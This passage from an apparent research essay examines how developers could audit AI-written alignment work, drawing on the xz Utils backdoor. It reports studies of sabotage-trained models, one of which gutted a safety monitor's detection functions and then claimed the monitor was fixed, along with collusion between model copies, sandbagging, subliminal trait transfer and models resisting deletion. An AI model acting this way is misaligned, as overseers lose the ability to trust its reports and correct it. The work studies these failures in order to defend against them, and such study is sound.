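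Counting larger units makes the task look smaller still. Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors examine "contributions", which they define by purpose and effect. One contribution might consist of hundreds of commits or agent runs. Auditors would choose many of them by importance or novelty. Developers can find some of the important ones mechanically, since software usually records which other software it uses.

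Someone has to judge which parts of an AI's output matter most, and xz Utils shows how easily that judgement can go wrong. Anyone ranking the project's files by importance would have put the decompressor near the top and the test inputs near the bottom, but the hostile code was in the test inputs.

Research can depend on earlier work without leaving any record. If an AI contributor reports that a promising safety method failed, a team may drop the method because of that result and never mention the experiment again. A list of dependencies would omit the result, since no later paper cites it and no program imports its code.

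Even a fairly good judge would miss some of these cases. Suppose there are eight harmful pieces and the judge has a 90 per cent chance of marking each one as load-bearing. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all eight get a full review is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. It would be lower if the contributor had deliberately made the harmful pieces look unimportant. The judge also needs to understand how the pieces fit together, and people lose that understanding when they approve work without studying it.

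Bodkin and colleagues would also choose some contributions at random, which gives developers a partial check on the judge. A few hundred random pieces from the unread pile should reveal whether the judge regularly sets aside flawed work that people do depend on, provided someone traces how those pieces were used. But a random sample will almost certainly miss planted flaws if the judge has set aside only one or two.

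## Whether AI auditors would miss what the AI author missed

An honest author corrects the mistakes it notices, so those left in its finished work are mostly ones it missed. If AI models have to do most of the reading in an audit, its success depends heavily on whether they would miss the same mistakes.

Collin wasn't an independent auditor of xz Utils either, because much of his review rechecked changes he had entered, edited or requested himself. Freund, an outsider, found the backdoor, and Collin's notes can't be used to estimate how many other flaws he missed both times.

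An AI audit therefore doesn't need perfectly independent auditors to match the one at xz Utils. But there is no reason to think that Collin and Tan, as two different people, tended to overlook the same things, whereas two copies of a model might, because they have identical weights.

### Blind spots, leniency and collusion

Suppose an AI contributor reports that a new training method makes models less deceptive, but some of the test questions also appeared in the training data. An auditor running on a similar model could approve the paper for any of three reasons. It might miss the overlap because models of that type seldom check for it (a shared blind spot). It might be able to spot the overlap in someone else's paper but judge a similar model's work more generously (leniency). Or it might notice the overlap and deliberately leave it out of its report to protect the author (collusion).

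Leniency, shared blind spots and collusion call for different remedies. Developers may be able to remove an auditor's leniency by changing how they present the work to it. That would not fix a shared blind spot, which requires a different auditor or a test that doesn't rely on anyone noticing the flaw. If the auditor is colluding, its clean report is no evidence that the work is sound.

### How often models make the same mistakes

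There is far more evidence about shared blind spots than about the other two, though most of it comes from exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

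Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the measure suits an audit quite well, because an auditor with a different wrong answer will still object to the author's. The error gets through only when both have the same wrong answer. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer.

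Pairs of models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did pairs with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had neither in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure they call CAPA:

CAPA = (*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*)

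Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer to a question, averaged over all the questions. Expected agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. A score of zero means the models agree no more often than their accuracies imply. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions accounted for little of the increase.

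Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the exact percentages matter less than the trend.

### What shared mistakes cost an audit

Suppose two auditors each miss a fraction *p* of the flaws in a body of work, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always coincide. The probability that both miss a given flaw is then

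*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If an AI author and an AI auditor each miss 20 per cent of flaws, both miss the same flaw 4 per cent of the time when their misses are independent and 12 per cent of the time when the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

The same formula applies to an author and an auditor. If each misses 20 per cent of the author's mistakes, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the auditor would miss 60 per cent of the mistakes that remain in the author's finished work. Tests on other people's papers might still show the auditor missing only 20 per cent of flaws.

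Auditors can jointly miss fewer problems even as the correlation in their errors rises, because better models also make fewer mistakes. Two auditors that each miss 20 per cent of problems, with a correlation of 0.3, jointly miss 8.8 per cent. Two better ones that each miss 10 per cent, with a correlation of 0.6, jointly miss 6.4 per cent. The trend Kim and Goel found means developers gain less from a second auditor than they would expect from its accuracy, but they may still be better off than with older models.

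As in the earlier example of 200 flaws, a shared blind spot sets a floor on missed flaws that adding auditors can't lower. The last two columns of this table show that developers can't detect that floor by looking at how pairs of auditors behave.

| Number of auditors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if flaws vary smoothly in difficulty | Missed by all, if a tenth of flaws are in a shared blind spot |
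|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 0.5% | 10.0% |

In the third column, an auditor's chance of missing a flaw varies between flaws, following a beta distribution with parameters 0.25 and 1. In the last column, every auditor misses all the flaws in the blind spot and has a one in nine chance of missing each of the others. The correlation between any two auditors is 0.44 in both cases. With two auditors, developers would see no difference between the cases, but with ten, the group with the shared blind spot misses four times as many flaws as the other group.

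Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often three or more all fail. Chen also tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. A simpler version of that statistical model was accurate for pairs but underestimated the joint failure rate by more as the group grew, which is what a shared blind spot would produce.

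Seventeen problems is a small number, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. Possible errors in the answer key are a bigger worry. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 models in an earlier comparison had got wrong, and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. Chen describes no check for such flaws in the mathematics problems. In a smaller programming experiment, Chen did check, keeping only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models failed on 5 of the 63 problems. Chen left out versions of models built for extended reasoning, which developers would probably want as auditors.

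Question format made a large difference to how often all the models failed together. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one model got each question right. Chen then gave 18 models questions from the same set without the options, and all of them failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. A panel of AI judges graded those answers, and the count of shared failures ranges from 3 to 19 depending on how strictly one reads their verdicts. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly reports that a standard correlation model fitted the joint errors of 12 models well on medical multiple-choice questions. When options are given, some model in a large group is likely to guess correctly. Auditors don't get a list of possible flaws, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often they would all fail together.

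### From exam questions to research

Auditing a paper also differs from answering questions in any format. Finding an error in a finished solution can be easier than producing the solution, so models that all fail on a problem might still catch a mistake in somebody else's attempt. On the other hand, an exam question specifies the problem, whereas a flaw in research could be anywhere, including in something the paper leaves out. The question-answering studies are good evidence that models share mistakes, but developers can't use them to estimate what fraction of research flaws a group of auditors would miss.

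*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) comes closer to that. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text, then gave the papers to a range of models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. If the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 0.015 per cent (the product of their miss rates), and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100.

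All seven undetected errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan before carrying it out) and about whether the paper reported every measure and exclusion. None of the systems flagged either omission. An AI contributor's research could be flawed in the same way if it left out failed runs, or tests whose results did not fit its conclusions.

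Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times, and the repeats found no further errors. Combining different models raised the total from 71 errors for the best one to 91, catching about two-thirds of the errors that model had missed.

These figures are rough. Litvak checked only some of the errors and verdicts by hand, and had made the errors harder to find after models easily caught the first set. The study also did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and someone would have to work out which were right.

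Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI systems on them. Most of the systems had false-alarm rates below 10 per cent. Three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they detected, so detection depends heavily on which model does the auditing.

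Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79 per cent of the numerical errors by reading and 91 per cent when it could also run code, although the margins of error overlap. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which must fetch and read the cited papers, found 47 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27 per cent. It had no such lead on the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models had already learned more of that literature.

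Tools are useful against shared blind spots because the result of a calculation doesn't depend on what the model finds plausible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which collected 45 scientists' opinions on AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, gives an example. One paper claimed to have tested its predictions on 1,000 random divisions of the data. According to one of the scientists, an AI reviewer read the accompanying code and found that it used only 68 fixed divisions.

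An auditor needs something to compare the work with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an outside specification, a reviewer from the author's model family can only check code against itself, not against what the code was meant to do. Collin had such a specification because he had helped design the file format.

### Whether models go easy on their own work

An auditor that can recognise a flaw might still excuse it in its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for this by having them rate work such as code patches and actions taken in an email account. In the baseline, the work arrived in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In another version, the same work appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced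 the work and rated it in a single reply.

In the baseline, there was a 0.99 probability that a model rated a code patch that passed its tests above one that failed. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. Ratings rose more for incorrect patches, where the bias did most harm, than for correct ones. In one experiment, models were five times as likely to approve insecure patches that they had written under the influence of malicious instructions hidden in the code. Giving a model more room to reason before it answered didn't consistently help.

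Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The leniency seems to come from having the work in the same conversation, not from being told who wrote it.

This is good news for a retrospective audit, because the auditor would normally see the work in a new conversation anyway. But auditors should give little weight to a contributor's approval of its own code if it gave that approval in the conversation where it wrote the code. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks and did not study long projects, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

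Models do not always defend their own work, even within the same conversation. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four mid-range models write drafts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters. When a draft broke a rule, a program confirmed the breach and checked that a proposed edit would fix it. The model that wrote the draft then decided in the same conversation whether to accept the edit, and a model from a different family decided in a new one. In 85 comparisons, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3 per cent of the valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4 per cent. This is the opposite of what would be expected if models defended their own drafts, but the difference of 5.1 percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance.

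The two studies are compatible, because Guey and Bougault tested an easier task. The author models in their experiment only had to judge a specific correction to a simple fault, whereas an auditor has to find the fault first. They also did not compare an author model with a fresh copy of itself, and the models they used for comparison varied in strictness, rejecting between 9 and 44 per cent of the edits. They estimate that the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 13 percentage points.

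Some apparent favouritism persists in a new conversation. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. But a grader that relies on its own knowledge will accept any mistake it would have made, so shared errors could produce this pattern without any leniency. A new copy of the AI author may therefore be a less lenient auditor than developers fear and still miss much of what the author missed.

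### Collusion between copies

There is much less evidence about deliberate collusion. None of these studies reports an auditor that recognised a flaw and hid it to protect another copy, and METR and Redwood Research noticed no specific case of this among their AI analysts. The attack on Hugging Face did show that many agents can work together towards a goal their developers did not intend, though that is quite different from covering up flaws in research.

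Khullar and colleagues point out that a model with no hidden aims can still be lenient in a way that looks like collusion. If an auditor approves bad work from its own model family, developers shouldn't conclude that it did so on purpose. Showing that the model isn't scheming also doesn't rule out leniency.

If an AI auditor did collude with the AI author, the usual ways of checking auditors would be unreliable, because the auditor could do well on every test and still approve the flaws that mattered. Developers who no longer trust a contributor because it deceived them therefore have a good reason not to rely on copies of it as auditors, however well those copies perform.

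### Finding more independent auditors

Chen's results suggest that using auditors from other developers would help. When one model answered the same questions several times, the correlation between its errors was 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If each auditor misses 20 per cent of flaws, then at these correlations two copies of the same model would both miss 16.8 per cent of flaws, while two different models would both miss 10.7 per cent.

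However, who developed two models is a poor guide to how different they are. On one of Chen's question sets, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Developers would do better to measure how much their candidate auditors' mistakes overlap than to assume that models from rival companies are independent.

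People probably have different blind spots from models, although Shenoy and colleagues found that human auditors often missed sabotage too. To find a flaw that every AI auditor missed, people have to read work that all of them approved, because the flaw won't appear among the cases where the auditors disagreed.

Checking a random sample of approved work takes a lot of reading. Suppose 1 per cent of the work is flawed and the AI auditors together miss a tenth of those flaws, so about one approved piece in 1,000 is flawed. A random sample of 300 approved pieces would have only a 26 per cent chance of containing a flawed one. For a 95 per cent chance, people would have to read about 3,000 pieces, which would take one reviewer at Collin's pace about thirteen months.

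Human auditors could save time by concentrating on the kinds of flaws models are known to miss. Litvak's results suggest starting with omissions, for example by comparing a paper with the full list of experiments in the contributor's logs. Telling the AI auditors to look for missing information might also help, but Litvak cites an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both versions of a document.

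Another option is to test the auditors on known flaws. Without such a test, developers could estimate the number of missed flaws from the overlap between two auditors' findings, but only if the auditors' findings are independent. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. In the earlier example of 200 flaws, 20 of them in a shared blind spot, each auditor finds 160, and they have about 142 of those in common. Together they find about 178. The usual estimate of the total is 160 × 160 / 142, or about 180, so the developers would conclude that about two flaws remain undiscovered. The true number is 22, because the estimate leaves out the 20 flaws in the blind spot.

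With planted flaws, developers know the true total. If a group of auditors catches all 300 planted flaws, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that the group would miss less than about 1 per cent of flaws of that kind. They learn little about kinds that nobody thought to plant. AI models wrote the planted errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' study, and a model is unlikely to plant an error that no model would think of. Litvak likewise thinks the most important limitation of that benchmark is that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones.

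Real flaws found by other means would make a better test, provided that the auditors' training data did not describe them. The xz Utils backdoor that Freund discovered would have been ideal in April 2024, but the training data of any model that developers might now use as an auditor probably includes many descriptions of it.

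## What can be revoked when the author is many copies of a model

Developers who want auditors from outside an AI contributor's lineage first have to decide which models count as the contributor. Revocation and attribution depend on the same decision. Revocation ends the contributor's access and authority, and attribution marks its past work so that somebody can review it.

At xz Utils, the name "Jia Tan" was enough to start revoking access and finding past work. GitHub suspended the account, and Collin ended the mail forwarding and removed the subdomain. Anyone could find Tan's past work by listing the commits under that name. Tan also had a handful of arrangements elsewhere, all under the same name. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Tan had arranged in March 2023 to receive bug reports from oss-fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software. Nine days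 before Freund's disclosure, Collin had also sent the Linux kernel developers a patch naming Tan as a joint maintainer of the kernel's xz code.

Developers can suspend every model they have any doubt about, because a suspension is easy to reverse, as when GitHub restored Collin's own account. They can then decide more carefully whose work to review, because each extra item takes time to read whether or not it turns out to matter.

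### What counts as the contributor

When the contributor is an AI, there are several candidates for what to revoke. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) starts with the instance, which is roughly one chat session. The essay *The Pando Problem* also considers the model, the model family, and a character that someone could recreate by fine-tuning a different model. *The Artificial Self* argues that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent boundaries. Developers can ask what would stop and what would keep running if they revoked each one, without deciding which is the true individual.

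| What developers revoke | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | The task it was doing | Every other copy, and any agents the instance had started |
| A prompt and tool set-up | All agents with those instructions and permissions | The same model under other prompts |
| A fine-tuned variant | Every hosted copy of that variant | The model it came from, and that model's other variants |
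| A model version | Every copy the developer hosts, under any prompt | Variants with their own weights, and copies on other people's computers |
| A family with a shared base model | Every version and variant the developer hosts | Models from other families that learned from its outputs |
| A successor trained on the contributor's outputs | Every hosted copy of the successor | The contributor itself, and any models the successor helped to train |

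Revoking only an instance or a prompt works only if the fault arose there. If an attacker hijacks one instance, ending that instance removes the cause. If the fault is in the weights, the next instance will have it too, and changing the prompt may hide it. Treutlein and colleagues trained models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and some other coding tasks but generally behaved normally elsewhere. A developer who moved one of these models to different work might have thought the problem was solved.

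Revoking a whole model family can remove benign models too. All five models in that experiment came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two of them were benign. A developer who suspended every model related to a saboteur would have lost both, and possibly the models it needed for monitoring and auditing.

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a similar problem. They imagine an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and brings in agents built on other companies' models. The system ends up using a defence contractor's network. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits to having authorised this. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals.

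Within one company, thin identity doesn't help an auditor much, because every copy has the same owner. Thick identity is closer to what an auditor needs, but Arbel and colleagues want it so that the law can penalize the right agent, while an auditor wants to know which other agents are likely to have the same fault. Two agents with quite different goals can make the same statistical mistake if they run on the same weights, so the weights are usually a better guide than the goals.

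### Traits that pass through training data

A successor can pick up a contributor's mistakes by copying errors in its training data, and reviewers who read the data have a chance of finding those errors. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could also pass a trait to another through data that seemed unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and it is harder to catch.

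*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on those sequences, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a small Qwen model.

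Their results suggested that the teacher and student must start from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why this would matter. Suppose the student has weights *θ* and the teacher has weights *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is the small change that gave it the trait. Let *J* be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight on the training examples. The two models' outputs then differ by about *Jδ*. One training step of size *η*, taken to reduce half the squared difference, moves the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

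*δ* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*) = *η*|*Jδ*|²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the examples are about, a small step never moves the student away from the teacher overall. If the student started from different weights, the two models' outputs would no longer differ by *Jδ*, and the guarantee would disappear.

Later experiments support suspecting every model that shares a base with the contributor, but not clearing all the others. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small teacher models a preference for an animal and trained student models on numbers the teachers generated. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of the students became more likely to name the animal than any control student was. The median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, 14 per cent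 of students beat every control, with a median rise of 2.5 points and a maximum of 18.9.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one training run, though smaller experiments with two runs per setting showed the same gap. Numbers may also transmit influence poorly. The paper cites other work in which influence passed between model families more readily through natural language, and an AI contributor would mostly produce text and code.

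Skills, as well as preferences, can pass between models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model improved at counting letters by as much as 32.5 percentage points after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to general instructions. A student from the Nemotron family gained almost nothing from such training. Its accuracy was 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control, although direct training on the task raised it to 80.9 per cent. According to the paper's full title, backdoors can also pass between models.

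Steering vectors partly explain why related models are more exposed. Researchers can often induce a trait by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that traits steering vectors could not induce, such as a love of raccoons or frogs, also did not transfer. The vectors that work are partly specific to each model, so less transfers to a different one. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's weights.

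A reviewer who read such data item by item could easily miss the influence. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with one drawn at random, keeping only the frequencies with which the biased teacher had started with each number. In the Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect survived, compared with 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore in the overall frequencies. A reviewer could have marked every sequence "OK", but might have found the signal by comparing the frequencies with those of an unbiased model.

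A record of who wrote what can also miss one model's influence on another. In on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use after a model's initial training, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student this way too, even though a search for text written by the teacher would have found nothing.

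These studies did not test whether a blind spot for research errors, a much more complex trait than a favourite animal, can pass from one model to another. Until someone tests this, it makes sense for developers to first check successors built on the contributor's own base model, and to treat models on other bases as less likely to have the blind spot but not rule them out.

### A model that helped to build its successor

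Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor agents and assess new models, according to Treutlein and colleagues. Suppose an older model wrote 50,000 training documents for its successor and 40 scripts that test the successor for deception, and the developers then lost trust in the older model.

They would have to suspend:

- every copy of the older model they host, with its credentials, its scheduled jobs and any agents it started;
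- its work monitoring or grading other models;
- the successor's training, if it is still going on, and any use of the successor where a hidden fault could do serious harm;
- the use of the 40 scripts in decisions about any model.

They would have to review:

- the scripts, and every past result that came from them;
- the 50,000 documents, and any data the older model selected or scored without writing it;
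- the successor itself;
- whatever the successor has already contributed.

If the developers suspended only the older model, the successor would stay in use, with a clean record from tests that the older model wrote. The developers should therefore check the test scripts first. A reviewer at Collin's pace could read all 40 in about a week, and running them on models with known faults would show whether they detect anything. Until then, the developers can't rely on a good score from the scripts, even for models that never used the older model's data.

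The developers could then examine the successor with tests that the older model had no part in. Reviewing the documents would take one person at Collin's pace about eighteen years, and that reviewer might still miss a signal spread across the whole set. A more direct check would be to train a second copy of the successor without the documents and compare the two. If that cost too much, the developers could use a smaller model instead, but it might not show the effect. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, transfer between Pythia models of different sizes was much weaker than transfer within one model.

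A model could also shape its successor on purpose. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its family. The statements expressed no wishes or values. When the models were given control over a successor, those trained to identify with something that can exist in several places at once tended to build the successor as their own continuation. The models were specially trained and chose between options in written scenarios, so this is weak evidence about models in ordinary use. It is still a reason to review what the older model selected for its successor as well as what it wrote.

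### What agent identifiers would do

Several proposals would give AI agents identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests ones that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. The fuller scheme in *IDs for AI Systems* attaches an ID to each instance, along with information such as past incidents, the system prompt and links to other systems. If one instance starts others, their IDs can point back to it. Chan and Kolt's team compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up its maintenance history.

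This is attribution, and it would help with part of the worked example. Developers could follow the links to find every agent the older model had started, and list the scripts and documents its instances produced. The IDs could also record that the older model had helped create the successor, but only if somebody kept equally good records of the successor's training data.

The record also has to be trustworthy. Chan and colleagues describe attackers who alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. They propose digital signatures to guard against forgery. Names that agents choose for themselves can't replace reliable IDs, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found when agents named themselves and their successors.

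Revocation gets less attention in these proposals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes certificates for claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access, and a way to revoke them. Revoking a certificate stops an agent only where someone checks for the certificate, and the 2024 scheme would let instances without IDs keep using services. A developer has more control over its own systems and could refuse any commit or training job that lacked a valid certificate.

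*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. Undoing past work is separate from revocation and is harder for research than for most software. A developer can restore an old version of a script in seconds, but can't remove one model's influence from a successor's weights that way.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. An owner who withdrew the certificate would end the authority of every AI in the company without counting them. But the certificate identifies only the company, so an auditor would still need internal records to find out which model wrote a particular paper.

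### The persona at xz Utils

Collin revoked the access of a persona, "Jia Tan", without knowing who was behind it. People who compare the case with AI usually assume he was dealing with a more firmly established identity. The commit history contains two email addresses and three versions of the name, including "Jia Cheong Tan" on a single commit in December 2022.

Other accounts helped Tan. "Jigar Kumar" began complaining about the slow handling of Tan's patches in April 2022, after Collin had accepted four of them. In June Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." "Dennis Ens" asked whether the Java version still had a maintainer, then suggested that Collin hand over one of the two projects. A year later "Hans Jansen" sent the patches that introduced ifunc, the feature the backdoor later used. In March 2024 Jansen asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. Nobody has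 shown that one person ran all these accounts.

Suspending Tan's account did not affect Jansen, who had no access to revoke. A list of the commits Tan wrote would also have omitted Jansen's patches, although Tan is recorded as having merged some of the ifunc work. Anyone who knew how the backdoor worked could still have found the patches by tracing its use of ifunc, regardless of who had proposed them. The developers of an AI contributor could likewise start from a known fault and trace what it depends on without first identifying the copies involved.

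Even the names on ordinary commits were unreliable. Collin wrote in his review notes on Tukaani that Tan had put a March 2023 commit in Collin's name, by agreement, because Collin had done a significant part of the work. For a January 2024 commit that added support for RISC-V processors, Collin wrote almost all of the main file and Tan made other changes. After the disclosure, GitHub closed all the project's open pull requests and recorded Collin as having closed them.

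Mixed authorship also misled people looking for clues. Colomar had suggested that some odd time zones in the commit history marked Tan's visits to an intelligence agency. Two days later, Colomar withdrew part of the evidence as a "red herring". Tan had reapplied some of Collin's commits with a setting that copied the author's date, including Collin's time zone, into the committer's field.

An AI developer's logs could show which instance wrote each line, whereas Collin had to rely on memory. If the logs were incomplete, though, the developer might have nobody who remembered enough to fill the gaps.

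### Stopping the model and keeping a copy

Shutting out a model can be simpler than shutting out a person. If banned, whoever ran the Jia Tan account could open another one the next day. A developer that takes a model version off its servers stops every copy running on them, without needing to know what each was doing. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them. The developer also has to track down variants that it deployed under other names.

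The developer can also keep the weights and study them. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly to reduce the risk that models will try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this would help only if a model's goals are attached to its weights and not, say, to a single conversation.

Hao and Ho's experiment supports that caution. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete every copy of them. But when an identical copy would take over the work, they approved their own shutdown in 74 per cent of answers, compared with 47 per cent for the untrained models. Models trained to identify with one running process never treated an identical copy as themselves, so keeping the weights might do little to reduce their resistance.

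If a copy of the model is preserved, auditors can test the author in situations they design, which nobody could do with Tan. A January 2026 test by Treutlein and colleagues shows that this can elicit sabotage. They made three saboteurs by training models on examples of sabotage, with the instructions that had prompted it removed. An automated agent then generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. In one, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the detection functions return empty lists and reported that the monitor was fixed.

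A human auditor had two hours to judge all five models. He put the chance that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97 per cent, and the chance for each benign model at less than 50 per cent. The automated agent, working alone, identified only one of the saboteurs. It had usually flagged sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but it lost those cases when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other bad behaviour. The human found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

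Even he missed some of the evidence. When researchers gave one saboteur model the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Treutlein and colleagues suggest this may itself be a case of subliminal learning, since they had removed the sabotage instructions from the training examples.

The main limit is that nobody had trained these saboteurs to conceal their sabotage. A model that recognised the audit could behave well until it was over. If a model only worked slightly below its ability, it would leave no incriminating transcript, and auditors would have to look for a drop in its average performance over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do that effectively.

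## Whether conceptual alignment research can be checked as code can

An auditor with a complete list of an AI contributor's work still has to decide whether each item is right. Collin could settle this for most of Tan's commits by compiling, comparing or running something. Some alignment research consists of arguments, which an auditor can't compile or run.

### What makes code checkable

An auditor can run code or compare it with a specification, and if the two disagree, at least one is wrong. With version control, Collin could undo one bad commit and leave the rest in place. A developer with a test that exposes a fault can find the commit responsible without reading any commits, by testing the version halfway through the history, ruling out one half and repeating. For 450 commits, this takes at most nine tests.

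The xz backdoor passed ordinary review because people miss things when they read code, just as they do when they read arguments. But Freund noticed the backdoor because the library behaved differently from a clean one, and a mistaken argument has no such side effects.

Auditors can remove a premise and ask whether the conclusion still follows, which is similar to undoing a commit. But they have to answer by reasoning, and they have no agreed specification of a safe model to compare the conclusion with.

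### Experiment, proof or neither

Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Experiments are the best means of evaluation when they produce a single clear number, such as how often a model tells users what they want to hear. He calls this "number go up". Most experimental science is less clear-cut because people have to interpret the results, but scientists have settled many disputes by repeatedly checking their ideas against data. Mathematicians have done so with formal methods, even when people rather than computers checked the proofs.

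Conceptual research addresses questions that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. In alignment, he includes attempts to define agency, accounts of how AI systems might become dangerous, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check it, regardless of how much original thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Fields like economics fall in between, and Carlsmith thinks economists' work is harder to evaluate because they often can't run controlled experiments. Even in philosophy, he finds a reasonable amount of agreement about which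 work is good, though much less about which answers are right.

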